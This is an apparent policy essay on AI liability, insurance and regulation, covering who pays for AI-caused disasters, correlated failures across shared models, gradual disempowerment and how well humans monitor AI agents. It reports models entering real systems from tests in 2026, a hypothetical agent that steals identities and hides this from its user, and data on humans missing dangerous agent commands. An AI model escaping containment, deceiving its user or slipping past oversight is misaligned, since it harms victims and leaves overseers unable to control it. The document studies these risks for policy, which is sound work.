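- The government would prepare to cover catastrophic losses above a layer of industry money.
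- It would license independent organisations to check AI systems against safety standards.

The database is the best supported of these. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will regulate AI well, also want the collection of standard incident data to be compulsory. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests adapting the federal terrorism insurance programme's yearly data collection, which combines information about insurance policies with a kind of war-gaming. This could help with disasters that have no history of claims.

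Government cover for catastrophes carries more risk, since it can reduce the incentive to prevent them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism programme has created this moral hazard, and both they and Allen prefer layered cover like that used for nuclear power. Allen also wants Congress to define in advance what would trigger the cover. He cites the drug company Merck, which claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers after a 2017 cyberattack. The dispute lasted until 2024 because the insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied.

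Licensed checking is close to ordinary safety regulation, except that companies would volunteer to be checked in return for legal protection. The organisation Fathom developed this idea and sponsored Allen's research. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that so much intervention is necessary. They argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI were exaggerated and that an insurance market would develop as one did for cyber risks. That may be true for ordinary losses, but the cyber insurance market grew without doing much to make its customers safer.

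### Regulation by other hands

Several of these devices can stop a firm before it causes any harm. To that extent they are prior regulation, even when a private company decides whether to stop the firm.

| Device | Who judges the danger | What happens to a firm that cannot pay or is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum assets | The state, when it sets the amount | It may not operate |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer | It may not operate without a policy |
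| Price-Anderson | The regulator, insurers and other operators | The regulator can revoke its licence |
| Friedman's shared liability | Competitors | They can press it to change |
| Trout's fee | A government agency and surveyed experts | It may not train the model |
| Weil's punitive damages | A court, after a smaller accident | It may operate until a court makes it pay |

Weil's proposal is closest to ordinary liability and shares its difficulty with firms that cannot pay. Friedman's proposal also takes effect after harm, though he hopes competitors will act earlier. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous abilities. A developer would then have to convince an insurer before training or releasing a system, much as it would have to convince a licensing agency.

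An insurer may be a better judge than an agency in some respects. It loses money if it underestimates the danger, and it can revise its terms faster than a legislature can change a law. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $20 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to insist on precautions that would keep a disaster from growing beyond $20 billion. The government could make those precautions a condition of the compulsory policy, but it would have to know what they were.

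## When an AI system causes a disaster: who pays, who is sued, who knew

Suppose a regional electricity company lets an AI agent open and close its power lines, and cuts the night shift in its control room from twelve engineers to one. A small software firm built the agent on a model it rents from a large developer. One night the agent misreads a fault and shuts down lines across several states, causing a blackout that does $200 billion of damage. The electricity company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. Shavell's tests have different results for the deployer, the software firm and the developer.

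### Who could pay

The leading developers are now worth far more than the $50 billion firm in the earlier examples. *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion, and *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) puts OpenAI's at about $1.25 trillion. On paper, either could pay for the blackout several times over.

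But market values can change quickly. According to The Information's *The Anthropic-OpenAI Valuation Gap*, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of between $1.26 trillion and $1.4 trillion shortly before its shares went on sale, down from an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. A disaster would reduce the company's value by much more.

The table shows how much of a loss each party could cover. The case with $100 billion left assumes that a scandal wiped out everything except cash. Anthropic's share sales raised $119.5 billion in cash. The $16 trillion loss is Friedman's figure for the coronavirus pandemic.

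| Loss | Developer worth $1.5 trillion | Same developer with $100 billion left | Electricity company with $10 billion | Software firm with $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | All | 50% | 5% | 0.05% |
| $1 trillion | All | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| $16 trillion | 9% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.0006% |

A collapse in the developer's value would hurt victims, but it could also encourage care. Shareholders who lose $1.4 trillion because customers leave are as badly off as if a court had taken the money, so they have a reason to prevent the accident even if nobody sues. This incentive works only if customers blame the right company. If they lost faith in every developer equally, a careless one would lose no more than its rivals. Shareholders also cannot lose more than the $1.5 trillion they own, so by the earlier formula, a $16 trillion disaster would be about 11 times as likely as it should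 be.

The electricity company decides how many engineers watch the agent, but it has much less to lose. It would act as if the blackout would cost $10 billion, which would make the blackout 20 times as likely as it should be, even if a successful suit were certain.

If an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, causes a disaster, there may be nobody who can be made to pay. The developer may be too small to cover the damages or beyond the reach of the victims' courts, and the user may be impossible to identify. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that open models from China would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.

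That prediction appears in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, who also asks which liability rule works best when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. He prefers negligence because, as Shavell argued, a developer can avoid paying anything by taking enough care. He imagines a developer with $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns of the table are derived from his figures.

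| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give it a significant incentive to adopt the two better regimes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. If a court required the advanced regime, the developer would spend $50 million to avoid a cost of $60 million. If the court required the comprehensive regime, which is best for society, complying would cost $200 million, so the developer would stay with the basic one. Complying would be worthwhile only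 for a developer with at least $30 billion. On these figures, negligence would work well for the largest developers but not for a start-up with a dangerous model.

Liability can also make a company more reckless after something has gone wrong. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may rush out a riskier model to try to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection". The company could keep taking such risks for years while the case moved through the courts, whereas a regulator with the power to suspend its licence could stop it at once.

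### Whom to sue

Everyone would notice the blackout, and investigators could probably trace it to the agent, but it would be harder to decide who should pay. The electricity company could blame the model, the software firm could say that its customer removed the engineers, and the developer could say that it never meant its model to run a power grid. The lights might have stayed on if the company had kept its engineers, if the software firm had limited what the agent could do, or if the developer had trained the model better. All three may therefore be but-for causes of the blackout, and a court would need some other test to divide the damages among them.

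Courts have not settled several questions that would decide such a case. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, list some of them:

- American courts have rarely said whether software is a "product", which would bring in the stricter rules that apply to defective goods. The most common answer is no, unless it is part of a physical object.
- If a criminal uses a model to do harm, the developer may escape liability if the court finds the misuse unforeseeable. States have disagreed about this for gun manufacturers and may disagree about AI too.
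- Judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. This would weaken liability for disasters even against a company that could pay.

A claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Parties settle most viable claims before then, so few produce a precedent.

The first major group of suits against developers concerns harms short of catastrophe, including suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. In one, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenage boy alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions, so courts will have to decide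 which precautions are reasonable.

Victims may be unable to prove that anyone was careless. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to steal people's identities and hides this from the user. The victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may not be one. Weil would make the developer pay whenever the AI's conduct would be wrongful for a human and no user or intermediary intended it or could have foreseen it. He helped write this rule into a Rhode Island bill.

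Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the system's behaviour itself, as it might if a piano fell out of a window. His rule would also help victims who cannot find an expert witness, since many independent specialists used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them. The two proposals differ most when a developer can show that it did everything reasonable, because under Weil's it would still have to pay.

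In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes making manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI, regardless of fault. Abraham and Sharkey doubt in *Untangling AI Liability* that any single rule can suit every use of AI. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that many scholars think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing law, and attributes this view to "technological exceptionalism".

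Responsibility was easier to assign for several accidents in 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organisations' real systems during tests. The company running the test had usually built the model too, so there was no separate deployer to blame. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues had described a similar hypothetical case, in which harmful software escaped from a developer's test and damaged computers worldwide. They thought the developer might be liable for negligence. Ramakrishnan points out that the special rules for defective products may not cover such a case, because the developer has not sold anything.

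### What the developer knew

Liability works best when the firm understands the danger better than a regulator does. An AI developer knows what its internal tests found and how often its model misbehaved before release. The electricity company knows things the developer does not, such as which lines supply a hospital. Perhaps neither knows what the model will do in a new situation.

The 2026 incidents show how large this gap can be. The developers had designed or commissioned the tests and knew more about their models than anyone else, but they did not foresee what happened. Anthropic reported in September that a misconfiguration had connected its tests to the internet, and that its models had discounted evidence that the systems they were entering were real. A court could judge the misconfiguration by ordinary standards, but would find it much harder to say how a developer should have prevented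 the models' mistake.

The threat of damages can encourage a firm to investigate such dangers, since a discovery may help it avoid an accident. Ramakrishnan's main worry is that the threat can also discourage investigation. If a developer's report identifies a danger, plaintiffs can use it to help show that the model caused their injury and that the developer knew of the risk and went ahead anyway. Proof that the developer knowingly went ahead can lead to punitive damages. A developer that never ran the test has no such report to hand over. Companies that sell toxic substances have had the same reason to avoid investigating, but society depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own products.

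Legislatures could reduce developers' temptation to avoid learning about risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, or treating such work as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that failed to look, and personal liability for directors who did not hire independent evaluators before a catastrophe. He doubts this would be enough, because a developer would still have some reason to avoid finding out as long as it expected to pay for what it found.

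A regulator would start out knowing less than any developer but could combine reports from all of them. If four companies each had one model escape from a test, each might treat its own case as a fluke. A regulator with all four reports would be more likely to notice a pattern.

### When liability moves, so does care

The developer can pay for more of the damage from the blackout than the electricity company can, which is a reason to make the developer liable. But the electricity company might then have even less reason to keep engineers in the control room.

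De Chiara, Manna and Singh model this problem in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (2025). An operator, their term for a deployer, asks an AI system whether to go ahead with something risky, such as a new bridge design. The advice is right if the system is reliable, but no better than a coin toss if it is hallucinating. The operator can pay to check the advice, which exposes some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but customers cannot see whether it has done so.

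If the operator is liable, it checks whenever checking is worth the cost, but the developer invests nothing in safety because it does not pay for accidents and cannot charge more for an improvement that customers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in safety, but the operator may check too little.

In their numerical example, the activity earns 4 and has a 30% chance of causing harm of 20 if the operator goes ahead without advice. Harm also costs the operator 4 in lost reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. The results below follow from their formulas. Net benefit is what remains after subtracting the average harm and all spending on checks and improvements.

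| Reliability before the developer invests | Chance of harm, operator liable | Net benefit, operator liable | Chance of harm, developer liable | Net benefit, developer liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 1.12 | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.6% | 2.04 | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 90% | 1.5% | 2.36 | 0.25% | 2.60 |

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best liability rule may change as AI improves. Operator liability is better until the initial reliability passes about 65%, when developer liability becomes better.

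When the harm would be a disaster, its probability matters more than the net benefit. At 80% reliability, developer liability gives the higher net benefit but makes harm nearly three times as likely. That may be acceptable for a faulty design that money can put right, but not for a catastrophe. Under operator liability, harm also becomes more likely when reliability rises from 80% to 90%, because the operator decides checking is no longer worth the effort. The electricity company may have reasoned the same way when it sent eleven engineers home.

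In the model, whoever is liable can pay. Suppose instead that the operator, like the electricity company, could pay for only a twentieth of the harm. It would then lose only 5 if harm occurred, 1 in damages and 4 in reputation. At an initial reliability of 50%, it would do best to go ahead without checking, whatever the system advised, so the chance of harm would be 30% instead of 1.5%. The developer would still have no reason to invest. De Chiara and colleagues mention an earlier model by Hay and Spier in which manufacturers pay whatever their products' users cannot. Under that rule, the developer would bear most of the cost of harm, but the operator would still have no reason to check the advice or follow it.

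Another option is to make the operator liable unless it checked, in which case the developer pays. This encourages checking, sometimes too much, because an operator may check only to shift liability to the developer. It also requires courts to verify that the operator checked. If the system is reliable enough, the operator prefers to skip the check and accept liability, and the developer then has no reason to improve the system.

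The difficulty comes from using one set of damages to motivate both the developer and the deployer. A rule that applies before any harm occurs could require deployers to have qualified people supervise the system, while the developer remained liable for harm. But a deployer could comply on paper with an engineer who approved everything the agent proposed, so the regulator would have to test the supervision, perhaps by inserting errors to see whether anyone caught them.

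Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that it may not matter who is liable. In the paper's economic model, one company provides an AI model to several competing firms, and all of them can spend money on safety. If the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and nobody's profits or safety spending change. For example, a travel agency that expected to pay $100,000 a year for its chatbot's mistakes might instead pay $50,000 in damages and $50,000 more in fees.

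In Tsoy's model, adding liability for the provider to what the firms already owe gives both more reason to prevent accidents. It also makes AI less profitable, which reduces the incentive to invest in it. The first effect is stronger if spending on safety can avoid most of the new cost. Tsoy also finds that firms using an open-weight model generally end up with less total investment in safety, because they lose the benefit of a provider's spending on behalf of all its customers.

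The two models give different results mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what customers can see. In Tsoy's model, firms know how much the provider has spent on safety before they agree on a fee, so the provider earns more from a safer AI model. De Chiara and colleagues also find that operator liability works perfectly if customers can see how reliable the system is. AI models have surprised even their own developers, so customers probably cannot judge safety well, particularly the risk of rare disasters.

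Tsoy's result also depends on everyone being able to pay, and the model explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The electricity company never expected to pay more than $10 billion for the blackout. Making the developer liable for the other $190 billion would therefore create new liability, and higher fees would not cancel the effect on how careful the developer is.

### Which tool should lead

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law, which covers suits for negligence and other wrongful harm, an important but secondary role. They would use it to fill gaps until there is regulation that applies before harm occurs, and then to support that regulation.

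Another problem with liability is that it lets each developer judge its own risk. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and their estimates of the chance of disaster range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Under liability, the company with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release its model, even if its estimate is the least accurate. A rule set in advance would hold all five to the same precautions.

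Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. He would add punitive damages for near misses and require developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer more cautious than an optimistic developer would also judge the risk. In his 2025 article, he argued that liability can work even while experts disagree about AI's dangers, whereas legislators have to agree on how serious the dangers are before they can write rules. This is an advantage for harms that a developer could pay for, but for larger harms, the most optimistic developer still decides how serious the danger is.

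Weil's strongest objection to prior rules is that nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. A regulator can require the precautions that already exist, but strict liability also rewards a company for inventing better ones. He thinks no rules short of a global ban on models above a certain capability could ensure safety. But rules can still help by requiring developers to investigate dangers and letting outsiders check the results. And liability gives a developer little reason to invent a precaution against a disaster it could not pay for.

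Weil concedes that, besides needing a smaller accident to happen first, his approach would deal poorly with foreign developers, government attacks on a developer's computers, and some indirect effects of releasing open models. For example, if one company's open model helped a rival catch up, and a third company then cut its safety testing to stay ahead, no court would hold the first company responsible for the accident that followed.

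Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about what courts can examine under negligence. Weil expects them to ask whether a developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have released the model, which is another case of the activity-level problem. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already consider such questions for medicines. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan is probably right that negligence can cover the release of a model, because that is a single decision and easier to judge than how many miles someone should drive.

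He also worries that strict liability would discourage developers from releasing models whose benefits to society are worth more than the revenue they bring in. A model that finds software flaws, for example, can help many defenders as well as some attackers. Weil would subsidise those benefits directly rather than let developers avoid paying for the harm.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, would rely mainly on contracts to assign liability. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), he imagines AI systems negotiating these contracts between developers and business customers. The terms could suit each customer, with developers accepting more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. Developers who took part would be protected from tort claims, and compensation would be more predictable than in a lawsuit.

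Readers who replied on Hyperdimensional objected that someone with no contract with the developer cannot negotiate terms with it. A factory in the next state that lost power in the blackout would be in this position. They added that the user who caused the harm might be unable to pay. Ball answered that contracts can help with some harms to outsiders and that people concerned with AI safety focus too much on such cases. He accepts that contracts alone would probably not cover catastrophes, and that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them. For those risks, he suggests collective insurance or technical standards.

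In *Judgement-Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the legal scholar Mitja Kovač argues for rules set before harm occurs on a different ground. He applies Shavell's judgment-proof problem to the AI system itself: an autonomous system owns nothing, so the threat of damages cannot deter it. For ordinary accidents, the law can solve this by making the developer or deployer pay instead, but that solution fails when the harm exceeds what those companies own or when nobody can find them.

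Ramakrishnan has moved towards favouring prior rules. In September 2024, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026, he thought that they were emerging and that prior regulation was urgently needed alongside negligence liability. In 2025, he and Ball had argued that a main task of regulation, at least for now, was to help society find out how large the risks are. Rules with that aim do not require a regulator to know in advance how to make a model safe. The regulator would still need enough experts on staff to recognise a superficial investigation, and the FAA had only 47 people to oversee Boeing.

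## Harm that builds up from many separate delegations

The electricity company that sent eleven of its twelve night engineers home could still borrow a few from a neighboring company in an emergency. If every electricity company in the region has done the same, none has engineers to spare. No single company created that danger or can remove it alone.

AI delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people used to make, with less human checking. Many separate delegations can add up to a disaster in two ways. Organisations may all fail at once because they rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes. Or people may gradually lose the skills, institutions and bargaining power they would need to take the decisions back.

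### Failing together

Suppose 100 hospitals in a region each use an AI system to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and each system fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, three or more hospitals fail on the same day about once in 18 years, and when only one or two fail, a neighbouring hospital can take the patients. If all 100 rely on one model that fails everywhere at once, the whole region loses its emergency rooms about once every three years. Each hospital has the same failure rate in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart from its own record.

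Using different models may help less than expected. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI models how they would trade in 64 invented market situations. Good traders should all buy when a price is too low, so the researchers removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the true value. The rest of the models' trading was still correlated, more strongly between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

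This matters because only independent errors cancel out. If *σ²* is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour, *ρ* the average correlation between models and *N* the number of models, the variance of their average is

*(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²*.

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues put the variance for a single model at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. By the formula, the average of 100 such models would have a variance of about 0.0101, nearly 50 times the variance if the models were independent.

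AI models then traded in a simulated market. With accurate information, they kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. But when every model read commentary claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than it appeared, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders.

The experiment was simpler than a real market, with only one asset, and its correlations come from just seven models. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so some of the effect may come from the models simply following it. But simpler algorithms have already failed together in a real market. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, trading programs with similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of shares.

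*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that shared algorithms do less harm than critics suppose. Its main example is hiring. If every employer ranks applicants with the same algorithm, the same number of people find jobs, because the number of jobs hasn't changed. The paper adds that a single algorithm is easier to check for discrimination. The argument about jobs doesn't carry over to emergency rooms. The number of patients who die when hospitals fail isn't fixed, and the hundredth failure does more harm than the first because by then there is nowhere left to send patients.

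### Losing the power to take decisions back

The second route does not require any failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Employers need staff, who can strike, and governments funded by taxes on wages need people to work. If AI does the work, that need shrinks, and people may keep the vote but have less and less influence through it.

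Humans could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. A company that keeps humans closely supervising its AI systems is slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, so it loses business. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves fewer people able to do them and makes delegation more necessary. The economy may grow quickly throughout, so the usual statistics would give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become "effectively irreversible".

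Damages could not restore the say people had lost over how their society runs. A payment might even make matters worse. If the state used taxes on AI profits to replace lost wages, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues give this as an example of solving a problem in one part of society by moving it to another.

The evidence that people lose skills is mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews research on doctors who use AI. In one of the studies, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. That study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*,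 followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no loss of skill.

But the AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so they had little reason to depend on it. All 13 also kept doing colonoscopies throughout. By contrast, a company that dismisses its engineers loses their skills immediately, even if they all remember the job well.

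Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the larger danger is speculative. He objects that these scenarios include the feedback that would worsen the harm but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition and political conflict. Societies have often shaped or resisted new technologies, and he thinks they would do so again.

He is probably right that the path would be less smooth than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, and they describe a mechanism but don't measure how likely it is. But laws are one of the main ways people resist, so expecting resistance is a poor reason to oppose them. People who wait for clear proof may also have less power to act on it. A strike, for example, works only while the employer still needs the strikers.

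### A hundred firms

Suppose 100 firms can each gain 1 by delegating a job to AI. If more than 60 do so, too few people will be left who can do the job, and society will lose 1,000. If 80 firms delegate, they gain 80 in total, and society has a net loss of 920.

Under but-for causation, none of the 80 firms owes damages, because if any one of them had kept its staff, the other 79 would still have delegated and the loss would have been the same. If exactly 61 firms had delegated, each would have been a but-for cause, because without it only 60 would have delegated, too few to cause the loss. A firm is therefore safer from a lawsuit when more firms delegate. Courts have sometimes relaxed the test when two fires merge and either alone would have burned the house down, but here no firm's delegation would have been enough by itself.

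Proportional liability would charge each of the 80 firms 12.5, far more than the 1 it gains. Firms would drop out until 60 were left, which is the best number for society. The charge wouldn't have to be accurate, because a sixty-first firm, whose share would be 16.4, would stay out as long as it expected to pay more than about 6% of that. The firms wouldn't have to be rich, since each would owe only a small part of the loss.

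Getting a court to do this would be difficult. The court would have to put a price on a society's ability to run its hospitals or power grids without AI, which nobody buys or sells. It would need a plaintiff entitled to sue over a loss that everyone shares, and a record of who delegated what. It would also have to accept a theory of liability that courts have seldom used, even in cancer cases. Firms deciding today whether to delegate have little reason to expect a court to do all this.

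A firm won't discover the danger from its own accounts either. Delegating saves the sixty-first firm exactly as much as it saved the sixtieth. Even if the 100 firms bore the whole loss, at 10 each, each of the 80 that delegate would still be better off by 1 for doing so, because the loss would come whatever that firm did. The 20 firms that don't delegate earn less than their competitors and may not survive. Survival and profits therefore show that a firm can compete, but not whether what all the firms are doing together is safe.

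The same is true of a firm's safety record. If an AI system sends customers the wrong bills, its owner loses money and gets complaints, so the owner fixes it. But as the people who could do the billing by hand gradually disappear, nobody complains until somebody needs them.

### Requiring a human to watch

A rule set in advance can apply before the count passes 60. The most familiar kind requires people to supervise AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which has yet to take effect, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. When a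 system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for the police and border control.

People are not very good at monitoring automated systems. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) traces this problem to Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with the monitoring, which is what they do worst. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large recent test involving Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software and used to ask users to approve each risky step. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and at some point one of its approval requests contained a clearly dangerous command.

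| Who checked the command | Dangerous commands caught, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| An automated check | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either of them | 943 (89.6%) |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that the automated check missed 116 commands and the testers caught only six of them, or about one in twenty. The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

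Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. Even so, the result counts against any rule that only requires a person to click "approve". Telling people about the problem may not help much either. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI still followed its wrong advice.

Automated checks don't fully protect against many systems failing together, because the checker is often an AI model too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model is likely to miss the same kinds of flaw when it checks software as when it writes it. If everyone replaced human reviewers with similar models, the average number of accidents would probably fall, but any accident that still happened might happen everywhere.

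Oversight can work better than this if the law requires the right kind. Anthropic's users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single step, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting. People seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run on its own more often but also interrupt it more when something looks wrong.

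*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists further remedies, such as limiting each reviewer's workload, making reviewers give reasons when they agree with the machine, and auditing a sample of those agreements. Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the machine's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* notes that this reduces over-reliance but that people like it less, so firms are unlikely to adopt it unless they have to. A regulator could check the result with Anthropic's method of inserting a dangerous request and seeing who stops it.

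The law also has to put the duty on the right company. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the deployer sets how many decisions each person reviews in a shift.

Even excellent oversight would not solve the problem of the 100 firms, because the danger comes from the activity level, which here is the number of firms that delegate. Article 14 regulates the care taken with one system at a time, so all 80 firms could comply with it and still be 20 too many.

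### Limiting delegation, or keeping a way back

A regulator could limit the activity level directly, for instance by letting only 60 of the 100 firms delegate. It could instead let any firm delegate as long as the firm keeps enough trained staff to do the job by hand. The table assumes that this fallback costs each firm 0.2 and that firms with a fallback do not add to the danger.

| Rule | Firms that delegate | Their net gain | Loss to society | Total |
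|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or but-for liability | 80 | 80 | 1,000 | −920 |
| Complete ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit of 60 firms | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Manual fallback | 80 | 64 | 0 | 64 |

Kaplow and Shavell's objection to fixed limits, that real harm seldom jumps at one particular quantity, does not apply in this example.

The regulator would rarely know where the jump was. Suppose it knows only that the highest safe number of delegating firms is somewhere from 40 to 79, with each number equally likely. Letting a forty-first firm delegate gains 1 but adds a 1 in 40 chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 25, so the regulator should stop at 40. Society then forgoes the additional gain of 20 it would have had at the ideal limit of 60, which is small compared with a loss of 1,000.

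The same arithmetic applies when the danger may not exist. Letting 80 firms delegate instead of 60 gains 20 and risks 1,000, so the limit is worth having if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 2%. These figures are invented, and a regulator would have to guess at the real ones, but they show that a speculative loss can justify a modest limit when the loss would be large and permanent.

Firms can evade limits on delegating decisions to AI by having an employee sign whatever the AI decides. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more valuable the forbidden delegation is, the harder firms will work to get around the rule. They expect such limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps".

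Requiring firms to keep a fallback sacrifices less of the savings from delegation than the limit does, so firms should be less eager to evade it. In the table, the requirement does better than the limit as long as a fallback costs less than a quarter of what delegation saves. Without a rule, few firms would keep a fallback, because each would pay its full cost of 0.2 for something that mainly protects others.

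American nuclear plants already work under such a duty. The NRC (2023), the federal nuclear regulator, was concerned that one hidden fault could disable several digital safety systems at once. For critical safety functions, it requires control rooms to have displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system and unlikely to fail with it. An applicant can propose another arrangement if the plant's design is as safe.

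Montana nearly adopted a similar rule for AI. An earlier text of a 2025 bill from the Montana Legislature would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to switch it off and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to have a tested plan for running the facility without AI. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed the switch-off duty before the bill passed. The enacted version, the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires the deployer to write a risk management policy after putting the system to use.

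The people who operate a fallback need regular practice, because they will take over when the machine has already failed. A regulator should also test firms together. If 80 companies each name the same contractor as their emergency staff, all 80 will pass separate drills, but the contractor will be able to help perhaps three of them if all 80 need it at once. Fallback duties deal much better with sudden failures than with gradual disempowerment, because a utility can rehearse a night without AI, but no drill can show whether workers still have the bargaining power they had ten years earlier.

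### Different suppliers, and licences

A regulator could require hospitals or banks to use a mix of AI suppliers so that one fault doesn't affect them all. Suppose half of the 100 hospitals switch to a second model that fails on one day in 500. The average number of failures would rise by half, but if the two models fail independently, all 100 hospitals would have failures on the same day about once every 1,400 years instead of once every three.

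The benefit is much smaller if the models share weaknesses. If half of the first model's bad days are also bad days for the second, all 100 hospitals fail together about every five and a half years. The findings of Ross and colleagues suggest that such overlap is a real possibility, and the problem is older than AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to do the same job failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes.

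Variety still protects against problems specific to one company, such as a faulty update or a bankruptcy. For shared mistakes, Ross and colleagues recommend testing how similarly different models behave, in addition to how well each performs. They also point out that variety will not arise by itself, because each user wants the most capable model available, even if everyone would be safer with a mixture.

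Having many suppliers makes any one failure less serious, but *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that competition may lead suppliers to neglect safety and that a regulator has more companies to watch.

Licensing could combine several of these rules. A hospital or utility would need permission to hand critical decisions to an AI system. The regulator could require a fallback or a second supplier as a condition, and could also refuse the sixty-first applicant, which no court would do. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that preventive measures such as licensing require someone to predict the harm and easily become too broad for a technology with as many uses as AI. Licensing only critical services would limit that problem, and many providers of those services already need a licence to operate.

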